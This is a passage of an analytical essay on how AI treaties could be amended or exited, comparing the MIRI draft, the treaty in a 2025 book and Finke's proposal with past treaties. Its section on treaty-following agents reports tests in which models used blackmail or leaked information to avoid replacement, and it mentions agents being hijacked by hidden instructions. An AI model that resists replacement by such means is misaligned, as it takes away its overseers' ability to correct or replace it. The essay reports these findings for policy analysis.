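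The drafters could make that more believable by letting an expert finding change the default. The Commission's scientists could calculate how many whales a hunt might safely take, but they had no power to allow the hunt. In an AI treaty, the limit could stay in place by default only until an expert panel found that a stated condition had been met, for example that outside testers could reliably detect a model hiding its abilities. (The draft treaties on superintelligence propose their own conditions.) The limit would then rise after six months unless three-quarters of the parties voted to keep it where it was. A government that opposed more powerful AI in principle could no longer block the increase just by refusing to agree to it.

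This would make a lot depend on how the condition is worded. A condition written this year might leave out a danger nobody has noticed yet. The three-quarters vote gives some protection against that, but only if most governments take the new danger seriously in time.

The treaty should also list its inspection requirements from the start. The Whaling Commission spent 12 years negotiating its requirements separately, while the ban stayed in place. Before lifting an AI pause, the parties could test the inspections by allowing one jointly supervised training run slightly above the limit. The chair's 2004 compromise on whaling would have begun in a similar way, with whaling in national waters. A government that refused even a limited test would find it harder to claim it was only being careful. The test would still carry some risk, since nobody can undo a training run.

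The Madrid Protocol offers a useful model for any deadlock that remains. Under a similar rule, if a large majority, including the leading AI states, approved an end to an AI pause but a few countries refused to ratify it, any party could leave after a fixed delay. Since one leading state's departure would probably end the pause for everyone, the holdouts could delay its end but not prevent it. The protocol's delay of at least five years would probably be too long for governments that expected large benefits from new models. A one-year delay might give the holdouts enough time to present their evidence and change some minds.

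## Draft treaties on superintelligence: who can change the limits and who can leave

The most detailed draft treaty on superintelligence is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a 2025 paper by Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. By superintelligence they mean AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They want a pause that stops anyone from building it until researchers know how to make it safe, which they think could take decades. The United States and China would lead the treaty and decide when the pause ended, and each could block almost any change to the treaty.

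The MIRI draft bans new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. It sets a lower limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training of models that existed before the treaty. Between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and developers had released many of them openly. Governments can't take back the openly released models, but they can try to stop anyone from improving them much.

A developer using between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to hand over its code and data beforehand, get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and use only techniques on an approved list. A developer using less than 10²² FLOP would need no permission.

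These limits are strict. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier in August 2025, took about three times as much compute to train as the draft would allow. Scher and colleagues set the limits below the level at which they expect models to be dangerous, but they call their figures guesses because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it.

The draft also requires anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, to keep the chips in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At full speed, they would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴.

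### Two vetoes

A technical agency would propose changes to these limits. An Executive Council would oversee the agency. Its only members at first would be the United States and China, and either could veto the agency's decisions. The agency's Director-General could change a limit immediately if waiting would create a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both governments approved it.

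Suppose testers discover in March that a model trained with 5 × 10²³ FLOP can design a dangerous new virus. The Director-General cuts the training limit from 10²⁴ FLOP to 10²³ the same day. China wants to keep the lower limit, but an American company is halfway through a training run of 8 × 10²³ FLOP, and the United States refuses. In April the limit returns to 10²⁴ and the company finishes its run.

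The emergency power is still useful. The UK Treasury can override the Bank of England before Parliament votes. That would be a dangerous model for loosening a compute limit, but acting first and voting later makes sense for tightening one, because an unnecessary 30-day delay does little harm. However, the two governments have only a month to agree on evidence that may be hard to interpret. A longer period, perhaps six months if either government supported the change, would make it harder to block the change by stalling until the period ends, but it would also let a government that was behind use a false alarm to delay its rival.

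Scher and colleagues rightly argue that requiring consensus makes the treaty resilient to short-term pressure to relax it, but the requirement also makes it equally hard to lower the limits in response to short-term evidence that they are too high.

The veto also covers enforcement. If China suspected that the United States had a secret data centre in Nevada, it could request a challenge inspection, which is a visit at short notice. The Council would have to approve the inspection by consensus, so the United States could block it. Each country could still rely on its own intelligence agencies and on routine monitoring of declared sites, but the two countries most likely to be suspected could each veto the strongest form of inspection in the draft.

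### How a fixed limit weakens

A fixed compute limit loosens as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. The table shows what would happen to the draft's limits if that rate continued.

| Years after signing | Compute needed today to match a 10²⁴ FLOP run | Limit that would hold capability constant | H100s that could do the work of 16 today |
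|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ | 16 |
| 1 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²³ | 5.3 |
| 2 | 9 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²³ | 1.8 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²² | 0.6 |

After three years, a developer at the limit could match what takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP today, well above the EU AI Act's threshold for extra duties. One H100 could do more than 16 can now, so inspectors would have to look for single chips. After a little over four years, a run small enough to need no permission would match the largest run the treaty allows today.

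A government that wanted more powerful models could therefore veto every cut to the limit and wait, without having to win approval for a higher one. The draft is about a year old, and no government has signed it. If the trend has continued, its limit is already about two-thirds weaker. Scher and colleagues expected some of this weakening and set the limit low partly to allow for it.

This is the main reason the draft also restricts research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to train across many small sites, and more efficient chips. Governments would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing the prohibited work, but research on specific applications such as drug discovery could continue.

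If these restrictions slowed the improvement from a factor of three a year to 20 percent a year, a 10²⁴ FLOP run after three years would match only a run of about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP today. Developers at the limit would need 18 years to make the progress they would otherwise make in three. The research restrictions could therefore matter more than the exact compute limit.

Restrictions on research would also be much harder to enforce than limits on chips, which inspectors can count. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to interview many of them and track where they work. But they concede that a few researchers with ordinary computers might develop a new approach unnoticed. A single invention can also weaken a compute limit as much as years of smaller advances. According to an estimate they cite, the transformer,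 the design behind modern language models, reduced the compute needed by a factor of about seven. Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea" and defend it here only because they see no other way to stop progress.

### More frequent reviews

Under the MIRI draft, the technical agency would test models trained within the limits to see whether the limits needed changing. All parties would also meet at a review conference every three years. If algorithms kept improving at their previous rate, the limit would have weakened 27-fold by the first conference. Scher and colleagues accept that the interval may need to be shorter. Whatever the interval, the conference could only assess the treaty, and the Council would still decide on any changes.

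*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews earlier proposals and finds compute thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. If algorithms become three times more efficient each year, this range equals more than eight years of algorithmic progress. The proposals also differ on how often to revise the threshold. One would have governments meet at least once a year, while other researchers suggest a revision every couple of months. With revisions every two months, algorithms would become only about 20 percent more efficient between them.

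Scholefield and colleagues propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. AI Safety Institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would set and revise a compute threshold. They would test models above it during development, and if they found an unacceptable risk, the government concerned would have to make the developer pause.

The proposal would let experts lower the threshold without waiting for diplomats. Governments would also give up less than under a ban, since developers could keep training larger models as long as the models passed. But the proposal doesn't explain what happens when the institutes disagree, which they probably would. For example, security rules might allow only the American institute to examine an American model fully, so the Chinese government would have to trust American officials not to be lenient with an American company. China had no official national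 institute when Scholefield and colleagues wrote, although five Chinese organisations did similar work between them.

Their list of provisions includes no withdrawal terms. If a final treaty also had none, the Vienna Convention would make leaving difficult, and a government might discover this only after signing.

### Who can rewrite the text

The United States and China could amend the articles of the MIRI treaty without the consent of the other parties. An amendment would take effect for every party as soon as the Council agreed on it. If the two countries decided that only they could host large training runs, the amendment would also bind Brazil. Brazil could recommend a different amendment, but the Council wouldn't have to adopt it.

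The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, has another version of the treaty. Under its *Article XIV*, any state may propose an amendment, a third of the parties must support considering it, and all parties must accept it. If the treaty's executive council recommends the amendment, it passes unless a state rejects it within 90 days. A single objection would stop the change for everyone, whereas a whaling country that objects in time exempts only itself from a new rule. Technical changes, including changes to the compute limits, would need only a majority of the council.

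| Change | MIRI draft | Book's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Compute limits | The US and China can each veto | Majority of the executive council |
| Articles of the treaty | The US and China agree | Every party accepts, or none rejects within 90 days |

The book's version suits a limit that may need cutting every year, provided that the council has more than two members. If only the United States and China were on it, a majority would again require both to agree. With ten members, the other eight could cut the limit over both countries' objections, and neither is likely to sign a treaty that allows this. The MIRI version is easier for the two leading powers to accept, but every other country would have to trust whatever they agree on.

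Neither revision article says what would have to happen before the parties lifted the limits. Elsewhere, Scher and colleagues suggest some conditions, such as a record of several years of solving problems in alignment (making AI systems reliably pursue what people intend) and strong controls on misuse. But these conditions wouldn't bind the Council. If every condition were met and China still said no, the halt would continue, much as the whaling moratorium outlasted the research meant to inform its review.

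### Leaving without the chips

Both treaties would last indefinitely. The book's withdrawal terms, in *Article XV*, are nearly identical to MIRI's. A state could leave if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardized its supreme interests, as under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), but it would have to give 12 months' notice. During that year it would have to send its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment to places the other parties approved, or make them permanently unusable.

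After a country left the treaty, the other parties could still take what the drafts call protective actions against it if they had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence. In the MIRI version, these actions range from cyberattacks to military strikes on data centres, which governments should use only as a last resort.

These terms address a weakness of the NPT, which let North Korea leave with its nuclear technology. But they depend on a government keeping its promise to surrender its chips after giving notice, which it would be least willing to do if it were leaving to race, because it would need those chips.

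It would also have time to use them. A country with 100,000 H100s running at 40 percent of full speed could reach the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in about seven hours. It could finish a run a thousand times larger in less than ten months, before its notice period ended. The treaty would forbid the larger run, and inspectors would probably notice it, but they couldn't physically stop it.

Scher and colleagues considered destroying existing chips and closing the factories that make them. A country that wanted to race might then need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against this because the world would lose the AI services it already uses, and because they think governments can track the chips. They admit that barriers to leaving are hard to make effective, and say their terms go further than any they readily found in past treaties.

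### A five-year agreement

Finke would make it much easier for states to leave. The treaty would last five years, with a possible two-year extension, and states could withdraw on four months' notice. He judges possible conditions for relaxing the limit by four criteria: whether they track the actual risk (accuracy), whether everyone can tell when they have been met (verifiability), whether they leave governments enough freedom to change their minds (sovereignty), and whether earlier treaties have used them successfully (precedent).

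| Condition for relaxing or ending the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A single worldwide AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
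| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Conditions specified later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

Finke considers accuracy most important, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. No condition scores high on both accuracy and sovereignty, so he combines several. His proposal has a five-year time limit and lets governments withdraw. During the five years, a new organisation would work out what progress in preparedness should mean.

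Preparedness includes safety research and society's ability to cope with effects such as job losses and cyberattacks. An expert council could estimate the chance of human extinction over, say, the next 25 years, with and without the agreement. But governments might reject the estimate because they could weigh unemployment or military risks differently from the experts. Finke proposes asking the council narrower questions instead, such as whether researchers can prove that a system will not produce certain harmful outputs.

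Even a narrow question can get a misleading answer. Finke describes a test in which people spent 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers from an AI system, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. If a treaty had required its parties to raise the compute limit once a system passed the first test, they would have raised it because of a result that the public soon overturned.

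The other conditions have more basic problems. A year without serious AI incidents is weak evidence of what more powerful models would do, and someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause an incident deliberately. If the limit couldn't rise until a global AI project existed, any country whose participation was essential could block an increase by refusing to join.

The notice periods differ partly because the authors have different threats in mind. Finke based his four-month period on how quickly a country outside the agreement could build a data centre and catch up. Scher and colleagues worry about a member that leaves, and want a year to disarm it.

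Finke's figure is based on a compute limit that only a frontier data centre could exceed, and he warns that the figure would change if smaller facilities were enough. Under MIRI's limit, an outsider would need a far smaller facility. About 1,000 H100s running at 40 percent of full speed could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a month, and a country could probably install that many in an existing building in much less than four months. By Finke's reasoning, a stricter limit needs a shorter notice period, so a treaty with MIRI's limits would have to rely on tracking chips in non-member countries rather than on letting members leave quickly.

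### Which exit terms states might accept

Countries with few AI chips could probably accept MIRI's exit terms, because they would have little to surrender and only members could own or operate large numbers of chips. A country such as Kenya would have to choose between using AI under supervision and having very little access to it.

The United States and China would find the same terms much harder to accept, because whichever left first would have to give up its chips while its rival kept its own. A government might agree to this if it feared its rival's departure more than being trapped itself, but both governments would have to feel that way. The United States would probably object more. Finke estimates that US models are about seven months ahead of China's, so the United States would give up a lead by joining, and if it then left, it would lose the chips it needed to regain that lead.

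Scher and colleagues write that in mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt. They suggest starting with smaller steps, such as advance notice of large training runs and confidential reports on the most powerful systems. They answer objections about exit by arguing that leaders who understood the danger would have little wish to leave the treaty. That may be right, but a government's view of the danger could change after an election, or after several quiet years in which the treaty had worked.

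Finke's terms are closer to what the two governments might sign today. A government that can leave lawfully has less reason to cheat, which matters most if the other members can't switch off its chips. But his terms offer much less reassurance, because four months' notice and a five-year term would give each side good reason to keep its engineers and data ready for a race. Agreement on what should replace the five-year term is also far from certain. Finke expects that American and Chinese experts surveyed today would give many contradictory answers.

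A reciprocal exit might be easier to accept than the one MIRI proposes. If either the United States or China gave notice, both would shut down their largest clusters for a year, under each other's inspection. Neither would have to shut down alone, and a government that only wanted better terms would have time to negotiate them. But both would still have all their chips and could start racing as soon as the year ended.

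### Locks that enforce the treaty

If governments can't trust each other to surrender their chips, they could build the penalty into the chips. Scher and colleagues describe three ways to do this, although they left all of them out of their draft:

- Each side could install kill switches in the other's chip clusters and shut them off permanently.
- New chips could need regular approval from several governments to keep working.
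- Countries could keep important AI infrastructure in a third country, which could seize or destroy it if the owner left the treaty.

Kill switches would make a threat to punish withdrawal very credible, but they would also make mistakes permanent. If American intelligence wrongly concluded that China had begun a secret training run, one order could destroy working equipment worth hundreds of billions of dollars. In a crisis, each government might also use its switch because it feared that the other was about to use its own.

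Licences are safer because the chips can start again once the governments renew their approval. But an unrelated dispute could stop the chips. Suppose both governments have to renew the licences every month, and each month there is a 1 percent chance that a dispute prevents renewal. The chance of at least one shutdown in five years is then about 45 percent. A shutdown would be a serious problem if hospitals and banks depended on the chips.

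It is also unclear how soon such locks could work. Scher and colleagues write that governments could develop further methods with "a little technological investment", but elsewhere they say remote checks on chips are at an early stage. They point out that an owner whose chips nobody has located could refuse to update the software. Inspectors would still have to find the chips before relying on a lock.

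### Agents that obey a treaty

*Treaty-Following AI*, an article published by the Institute for Law & AI, proposes building the commitment into AI agents instead. A government's agents would follow its instructions unless doing so would break a particular treaty. If an official told an agent to hack a power grid that the treaty protected, the agent would refuse.

The article argues that governments will need something like this as they give more work to AI. People sometimes refuse illegal orders or tell journalists about them. An AI agent loyal only to its government might do neither, and might even break a treaty without being told to if that helped its government. The article cites research in which AI agents were much more likely than people to comply with requests to cheat. Other countries would struggle to tell whether a government had ordered a violation, so even an honest government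 would find it harder to make credible promises.

A leading country might offer to share its gains from AI if others stopped racing, then lose interest in sharing once it was too far ahead for anyone to enforce the deal. The article suggests that treaty-following agents could also turn such promises into "nearly irrevocable commitments".

AI agents can't yet be relied on to follow a treaty. In tests that *Treaty-Following AI* cites, leading models resorted to blackmail or leaked sensitive information when they faced replacement, often despite direct orders not to. An attacker could also hijack an agent with hidden instructions. Even a well-behaved agent might reason that treaties bind only states and so don't apply to it. Governments could close that loophole by naming the covered models in the treaty, but they would still have to check that no one was secretly running other agents.

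It may also be difficult under current law to hold a government responsible for what its autonomous agent did. The article recommends treating an agent's actions as those of the state that deployed it, so that other countries could hold that state to account.

### When nobody can correct the rule

A government that thinks an ordinary treaty has become harmful can break it and accept the consequences. Ukraine, for example, suspended the landmine ban while it was being invaded, although it had no clear legal right to. An effective lock would remove that option, which is useful if the government is being opportunistic but dangerous if the treaty is wrong.

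A compute limit could turn out to be too low or too high. If engineers built a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP into every new chip and nobody could alter it, the chips would still block larger training runs after researchers found a way to make them safe, and would still allow runs of 10²³ FLOP after better algorithms made those dangerous. Governments could instead build chips whose limit changes only when both the United States and China approve the change with digital keys. The two countries could then correct a mistake they both recognized. But each would have the same veto as on MIRI's Council, and the other could no longer get around it by breaking the treaty.

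The same problem arises with AI agents. An agent that consulted the current treaty text could follow amendments and recognize a lawful withdrawal, so it would be no more rigid than the treaty. But someone has to control which text it consults. If its own government could replace the text without the other parties' approval, other countries would have little reason to trust the agent. If every party had to approve the replacement, a single party could refuse and keep the agent following a rule that all the others considered dangerous.

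Governments could correct a badly designed hardware lock in the next generation of chips, since AI chips usually become obsolete within a few years. But this might take much longer under the MIRI treaty, because its ban on research into better chips would keep the old ones competitive.

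## What the cases share and where they differ

Almost all the older rules have applied to someone who wanted to escape them, but no government has had to decide whether to leave a treaty on superintelligence, because none has joined one.

| Rule | Who could change or suspend it | Cost of leaving or breaking it | Pressure | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Parliament and Council, on a Commission proposal | Small for legislators | Late standards, worries about competitiveness | Legislators postponed the high-risk duties |
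| Colorado's 2024 AI law | Legislature and governor | Small for legislators | Business complaints, federal threats | Legislators replaced it before it applied |
| Bank of England's control of interest rates | Treasury, for up to three months | A public row | Financial crisis of 2007–2008 | No override as of 2020 |
| Spain's solar tariff | Government, by decree | Arbitration awards (mostly unpaid), less investment | Debt crisis | Government cut the payments |
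| Anthropic's pledge to pause | The company's board | Reputation | Rivals, ambiguous test results | Company dropped the general pledge |
| WTO tariff ceilings | Each government, under an escape clause | Retaliation after a safeguard, very little after a security claim | Competition from imports | System survives, but the US uses security claims |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | The parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states | Sanctions, lost protection | Neighbours' weapons, slow disarmament | One state left |
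| Landmine ban | The parties together | Goodwill | Russia's invasion of Ukraine | Five states left, Ukraine suspended it |
| Montreal Protocol | Two-thirds of the parties, with majorities of both rich and developing countries | Trade bans | Faster ozone loss, cheap substitutes | Parties cut the CFC limit to zero |
| Antarctic mining ban | Every consultative party, until 2048 | No ordinary way to leave | Very little | Unchanged |
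| Whaling moratorium | Three-quarters of the votes | Small for Norway, lost fishing rights for Japan in the 1980s | Whaling countries | Ban remains, three countries whale |
| MIRI's draft treaty | The US and China jointly | A state's largest chip clusters | None yet | Unsigned |

The table gives mixed support to three assumptions that people often make when arguing about AI treaties: that parties stay in when leaving would hurt them, that rigid rules attract fewer members or ask less of them, and that rules that are easy to amend weaken over time. Each fits some rows and not others. A dozen rules are too few to settle whether these assumptions hold, especially since most of the rules are famous because something went wrong. Researchers have tested versions of all three on much larger samples.

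### Costly exit

In *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (2026), von Borzyskowski and Vabulas searched news databases and archives for exits from a set of 534 organisations and found 488 since 1914. About four-fifths were withdrawals and the rest were suspensions. There have been only three or four withdrawals a year worldwide, and governments carry out about 10 percent of their threats to leave.

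Many of those threats are attempts to bargain, like North Korea's first notice of withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 2018 President Trump threatened to leave the Universal Postal Union, won lower costs for the United States, and dropped the threat before the waiting period ended.

States are no more likely to leave organisations with tough enforcement than those with weak enforcement, according to von Borzyskowski and Vabulas. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants inspections in an AI treaty. States are more likely to leave when their government's preferences have moved away from those of other members, or when they are losing power and want to bargain while they still have some leverage. By this logic, the United States would be most likely to threaten to leave an AI treaty when its lead over China was shrinking.

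These findings don't show how much a member loses by leaving. Schmidt (2023), in *Damaged Relations*, estimated one part of that loss, using 2,579 multilateral treaties in the UN's registry from 1945 to 2010. He studied 222 cases in which a state was the first to leave a treaty while others stayed in. For each case, he compared how often the remaining members and similar countries outside the treaty joined other treaties to which the departing state already belonged.

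Over the seven years after an exit, the members joined 7.9 percent fewer such treaties relative to the outsiders. For a typical treaty with 25 members, that means about 339 ratifications instead of 368. The outsiders didn't react. To check whether relations had already been deteriorating, Schmidt reran the analysis as if each exit had happened two years earlier and found no drop.

Losing 29 ratifications would hardly deter a government that thought it was about to lose an AI race. But the estimate comes only from states that judged leaving to be worth the consequences. The exits that would have had the worst consequences presumably never happened. Only nine of the 222 exits were from security treaties, so Schmidt's average is also a poor guide to how the United States would react if China left an agreement limiting compute.

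The cases suggest that a penalty works best when a powerful partner can impose it quickly on something the government cares about. President Bush lifted his steel tariffs within weeks of losing at the WTO, when European retaliation was close. Japan gave up its objection to the whaling moratorium when its access to American fishing grounds was at risk. By contrast, Spain has kept its cuts, though its creditors have spent more than a decade in court.

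### States that meant to comply anyway

Suppose 100 countries are considering a limit on training compute. Fifty never intended to exceed it, but within ten years the other 50 will be tempted to. If leaving is very hard, only the first 50 sign, and none of them leaves. If leaving is easy, all 100 sign. Twenty of the tempted countries later leave, but the other 30 stay and obey the limit because they have signed.

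Counting how many members stayed would give the wrong answer about which of the two treaties works better. The second loses a fifth of its members but still restrains 30 countries, while the first keeps all its members without changing anyone's behaviour.

The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom raised this selection problem in 1996. Other scholars had pointed out that states usually obey their treaties, even without much enforcement. Downs and colleagues replied that this may be because states mostly sign treaties that require what they would have done anyway. They therefore measured a treaty's depth by how much it changes what states do, compared with what they would have done without it.

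*Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?* (Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues, 2013) quotes the example of a plan to protect the Mediterranean. Governments reached consensus by removing any meaningful restrictions on dumping, and pollution increased.

The selection problem makes several rows of the table less impressive. Most members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty never had a realistic nuclear programme, and hardly anyone wanted to mine Antarctica. The most informative parties are those whose interests changed after they joined. Finland and Poland came to want mines and left the landmine ban, whereas Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed. Spain promised payments during a boom, then cut them in a crisis. Similarly, if 80 countries without a large AI developer signed a compute limit and none broke it, it would be hard to judge whether the limit had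 worked.

Selection can also make strict treaties look worse than they are, because states may add strong enforcement when they expect members to cheat. Those members may then cheat more often than members of weaker treaties, even if the enforcement helped. Comparing strict treaties with lax ones can therefore overstate or understate the benefit of strictness.

### Rigid rules and membership

Fully rigid treaties are rare. In a random sample of 234 agreements from the UN's registry, 70 percent have a withdrawal clause and 19 percent have an escape clause (Koremenos 2016, *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*). Only 13 agreements, about 6 percent, have neither of these nor a limited term. Limited terms are common even where governments want investors to rely on the agreement. *(Re)discovering the continent*, another chapter of the same book, reports them in over 80 percent of economic agreements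 and just over half of environmental ones.

This suggests that states dislike treaties they can't leave. But a sample of finished treaties excludes those that negotiators abandoned, and it doesn't show how many states would have joined the same treaties with stricter terms.

Bernauer and colleagues studied membership more directly. They coded the texts of 211 global environmental treaties and used a regression to relate each treaty's features to the number of countries that had ratified it by 2006, controlling for how long it had been open.

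| Feature of the treaty | Difference in ratifications |
|---|---|
| Specific numerical targets | 30% fewer |
| Monitoring | No significant difference |
| Enforcement | No significant difference |
| Dispute settlement | 29% more |
| Assistance for all members | 79% more |
| Assistance for developing countries | 648% more |

Specific targets seem to discourage countries from joining agreements, which is a concern for a compute limit. The results for monitoring and enforcement are more encouraging, but Bernauer and colleagues acknowledge that these provisions may have been too weak to deter countries.

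Other evidence is less favourable to strict terms. Spilker and Koubi followed the decisions of 162 countries on 220 environmental agreements between 1950 and 2000, and found that "hard" treaties deter ratification, as does a domestic rule that a supermajority of legislators must approve the treaty. Their method may detect reluctance better than counting each treaty's members at the end, because it follows individual countries over time. For AI, it seems safer to assume that serious inspections will deter some countries from joining.

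The estimated effect of assistance for developing countries on ratifications is too large to take literally. The model predicts 145 ratifications for the Montreal Protocol, close to the actual 164, but only about 19 without assistance, fewer than the protocol had before its fund existed. Treaties that offer such help probably attract poor countries for other reasons too. Still, the Montreal Protocol combined strict numerical limits, monitoring and enforcement with nearly universal membership, so strictness doesn't make a treaty unpopular if joining also brings benefits. Access to AI services might persuade Kenya to accept inspections, but the United States and China already have such services of their own.

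Rigid rules might also be shallower, because governments that can't escape a promise will promise less. The best evidence comes from trade agreements. Baccini and colleagues estimate that the deepest agreement in their sample is 63 percentage points more likely than the shallowest to have all four of the escape clauses they looked for, though the causation could run either way.

*Contracting around International Uncertainty* finds that states are more likely to limit how long an agreement lasts when they are less sure what it will bring. But *Tightening or loosening* finds that when uncertainty rises sharply during trade talks, governments sign deeper agreements without consistently making them more flexible. It argues that governments do this to reassure firms. With AI, a government unsure what its rival will build may insist on a way out of an agreement, while the companies that invest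 in testing laboratories may ask it to give that up.

### Easy amendment

National constitutions offer the longest record of how rules survive. *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, by Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, uses historical data from many countries to study which conditions raise the risk that a constitution will end. Only half of constitutions last more than nineteen years. (The publisher's description gives nine years, apparently by mistake.) An earlier draft, *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (2007), identifies ambitious leaders as a main threat and finds that wars and other crises also destabilize constitutions.

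Elkins and colleagues count ease of amendment among the design features that help a constitution survive, because politicians who can't amend a constitution may replace it. If this applied to AI rules, it would contradict the idea that easy amendment erodes them.

A document can remain in force after some of its promises have been removed. For example, a president can amend the constitution to remove the term limits that restrained him. Anthropic's safety policy is still in place after more than eight revisions, but it no longer includes the general pledge to pause. A rival or an investor relying on a particular promise therefore can't judge how durable it is by the age of the document.

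It is also unclear how much formal amendment rules matter. *Constitutional Rigidity and Amendment Rate* contrasts the older view that the amending clause is the most important part of a constitution with Ginsburg and Melton's question of whether it matters at all. They studied 790 constitutions and found that the formal rules didn't significantly predict how often countries amended their constitutions. They suggest that countries have different amendment cultures, so a change that seems routine in one country may shock people in another. An AI treaty would start without an amendment culture, so a two-thirds rule copied from elsewhere might work quite differently.

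In these cases, parties have used easy changes both to tighten commitments and to loosen them. Parties to the Montreal Protocol used adjustments to make its limits much stricter, whereas AI companies mainly loosened their own pledges. Science and cheap substitutes partly explain the difference. So does the fact that a company can relax its pledge alone, while a country that wants a looser ozone limit has to persuade most of the others. Whether a party can loosen its own commitment alone may therefore matter more than how many steps an amendment takes.

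The Bank of England is a partial exception because the Treasury could act alone to override it. The Treasury had to do so publicly, and as of 2020 it never had.

### One president and 66 organisations

The United States has left the Paris climate agreement twice, each time on a president's decision. A country must wait three years after joining before it can give notice of withdrawal, and another year before the withdrawal takes effect. President Trump announced the first withdrawal in June 2017, but it took effect only on 4 November 2020, the day after he lost an election. The country rejoined under his successor after 107 days outside the agreement.

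When Trump returned to office in January 2025, the second three-year wait had already ended. He gave notice that month, and the United States was out a year later. The three-year wait and the one-year notice period together last as long as a presidential term, so a president who joins on the first day can't stop the next one from giving notice immediately.

The delay before the United States could leave the Paris Agreement also achieved less than it seemed to. Trump had said in 2017 that the country would immediately stop carrying out the agreement, so for more than three years it was a member mainly in name. The same could happen with an AI treaty if a departing government stopped admitting inspectors on the day it gave notice.

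After deciding to leave the Paris Agreement, Trump ordered a review in February 2025 of every intergovernmental organisation to which the United States belonged (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, *Exit from International Organizations*, 2025). On 7 January 2026 he announced that the United States would leave 66 international bodies, about half of them part of the UN.

The list was less sweeping than it looked. By von Borzyskowski and Vabulas's count, it included only a handful of the roughly 90 formal intergovernmental organisations that the United States belongs to, such as the International Tropical Timber Organization. Some of the other bodies on it, including the UN University, don't have member states, so the United States had no membership to give up. It stayed in the UN itself, where it has a veto in the Security Council, and in the World Bank, where it has more votes than any other member.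 This is some support for giving the leading AI states a veto, even though vetoes can cause deadlock, because governments are slower to leave organisations they can control.

Other countries don't usually follow a state that leaves, although the risk is higher when the state is powerful. After the United Kingdom left the UN Industrial Development Organization in 2012, eight more countries left within five years. Arias, in *When Trump withdraws from global agreements, will the public follow?*, thinks such cascades are unlikely now and expects the Paris Agreement to continue. Heinkelmann-Wild (2021), in *After Exit*, links an institution's resilience after an American exit to its authority and to whether other countries can take the lead. The EU and China can keep climate talks going, but no third country could replace the United States in a treaty meant to prevent a US-China race.

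About half of the states that leave an organisation later return. The United States has left UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, twice and rejoined both times, and its third departure takes effect on 31 December 2026. UNESCO can operate without a member for a few years, but a compute limit probably wouldn't work if a member left for four years, because that is long enough to train several generations of models.

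A legislature can prevent one person from deciding alone to leave an agreement. Since 2023, US law has barred the president from withdrawing the country from NATO without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. Such a rule wouldn't stop an exit that legislators also wanted. In all five countries that left the landmine ban, parliament voted to leave. But a similar rule might have kept the United States in the Paris Agreement, if Congress had been willing to pass one.

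### The differences that matter most for AI

**Whether harm can be undone.** Whale populations can recover after a few bad seasons, and Spain could still pay its investors, but nobody can undo a training run. When harm is permanent, penalties imposed afterwards are useful only if the prospect of them deters violations, and a member that rejoins after four years does not undo the harm it did while outside. This is the main reason not to take much comfort from how rarely states leave treaties, since a low exit rate is reassuring only if the treaty can survive an exit.

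Every penalty in the table depends on someone detecting the breach, and a secret training run is much harder to detect than a tariff or a banned gas. A mild penalty that a government thinks is likely may deter it more than a severe one it expects to avoid.

**The treaties differ in how many critical parties they have, meaning parties they can't survive without.** The Non-Proliferation Treaty survived North Korea's departure, whereas the ABM Treaty ended when one of its two critical parties left. Suppose each critical party has an independent 1 percent chance of leaving each year. A treaty with two critical parties then has an 82 percent chance of keeping both for ten years, while a treaty with ten has a 37 percent chance of keeping them all. If cheaper training allowed ten countries to build dangerous models, an AI treaty would become much more fragile, even if each government was as committed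 as before.

The cases also differ in how fast the technology changes. The ozone treaty's parties can wait four years between reviews because CFCs do the same damage every year. At the rate of algorithmic progress that Scher and colleagues cite, a compute limit would weaken about 81-fold in four years. Schmidt measured the losses from leaving over seven years, but a government that expects AI to decide the balance of power in two years won't care much about losses after that.

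## Which AI rules to make hard to change

The risk of permanent harm is a reason to make some AI rules hard to relax, and fast technical change is a reason to revise others often. People who argue for firm rules and those who argue for flexible ones often have different rules in mind.

### Red lines or expiry dates

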